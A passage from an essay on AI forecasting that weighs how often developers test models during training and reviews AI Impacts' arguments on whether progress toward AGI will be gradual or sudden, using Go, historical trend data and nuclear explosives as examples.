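The less a developer can predict before training, the more it has to test during training. In a run that lasts 100 days on a fixed number of chips, a developer that tests the model each time its compute doubles would run the last three tests on days 25, 50 and 100. An ability that appeared on day 51 would go unnoticed for 49 days. Testing every five days would cut the delay to at most five days. A reliable scaling law would let the developer estimate the model's abilities between widely spaced tests, but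 without one it can't assume that a model that failed a test on day 50 will still fail it on day 60.

Testers can gain some time by giving an unfinished system more attempts and more computing power than users will. This helps only if the developer has decided beforehand what result would make it stop. It also leaves outsiders dependent on the developer, unless independent testers have access to models before training ends.

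### Why progress might be gradual anyway

The lack of a known scaling law matters less if competition keeps progress gradual. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews the usual arguments for a sudden jump and finds none convincing, though it treats the question as open.

One argument for a large jump in AI progress is that a developer with a single advanced system could immediately run a huge number of copies. AI Impacts replied that this is true of all software. A new audio player can be copied to many machines, but on each it replaces one that was only slightly worse, so people adopt it gradually. Another argument is that extra hardware might bring unusually large gains in intelligence. AI Impacts answered that developers would then already be using enormous amounts of hardware by the time they got close to advanced AI. A third argument is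 that intelligence has a simple core, as Byrnes also believes. AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple things, and large jumps have still been rare.

These replies share Christiano's assumption that somebody will already have made any easy gain. Historical data give it some support. Grace found an average of 4.6 jumps per trend in product features, such as ship size, and 0.7 in the other trends. Features that were not the main point of a product jumped more than its overall performance did. Even in trends chosen for their jumps, large, clear jumps accounted for only 14% of total progress.

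Go partly supports the assumption. Other teams were also adding neural networks to their programs in the months before AlphaGo's victory became public. Facebook's program rose by two or three ranks in a few months to a solid 5 dan, a strong amateur level, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan. If DeepMind had never worked on Go, these programs would probably have reached professional strength a little later and in smaller steps.

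But Go is also a counterexample to the reply about hardware. Large gains from extra hardware were available, but no team had pursued them because nobody with enough money had cared about Go. AI as a whole now attracts far more investment, so language models are less likely to have such unpursued gains. We can infer little from that investment about a method that only a few people are working on.

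The claim that jumps are rare has weakened as well. When AI Impacts reviewed the arguments, it had verified around five jumps equal to more than ten years of progress and had not finished looking. The completed study found ten events that each clearly produced a jump equal to over a century of progress, and Grace wrote that large jumps were more common than she had thought. AI Impacts also said it would think jumps near AGI more likely if recent AI progress included a substantial jump in something people had been trying to improve. It had not investigated whether AlphaZero was such a case.

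Steady progress in the things people pay for can also hide a jump in something else. Before 1945, the best explosives were about twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful, which let a single plane destroy a city. AI Impacts counts this as a jump of roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Yet it found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, because the first nuclear weapons were so expensive. Someone who tracked only the price of explosives might have seen nothing unusual.
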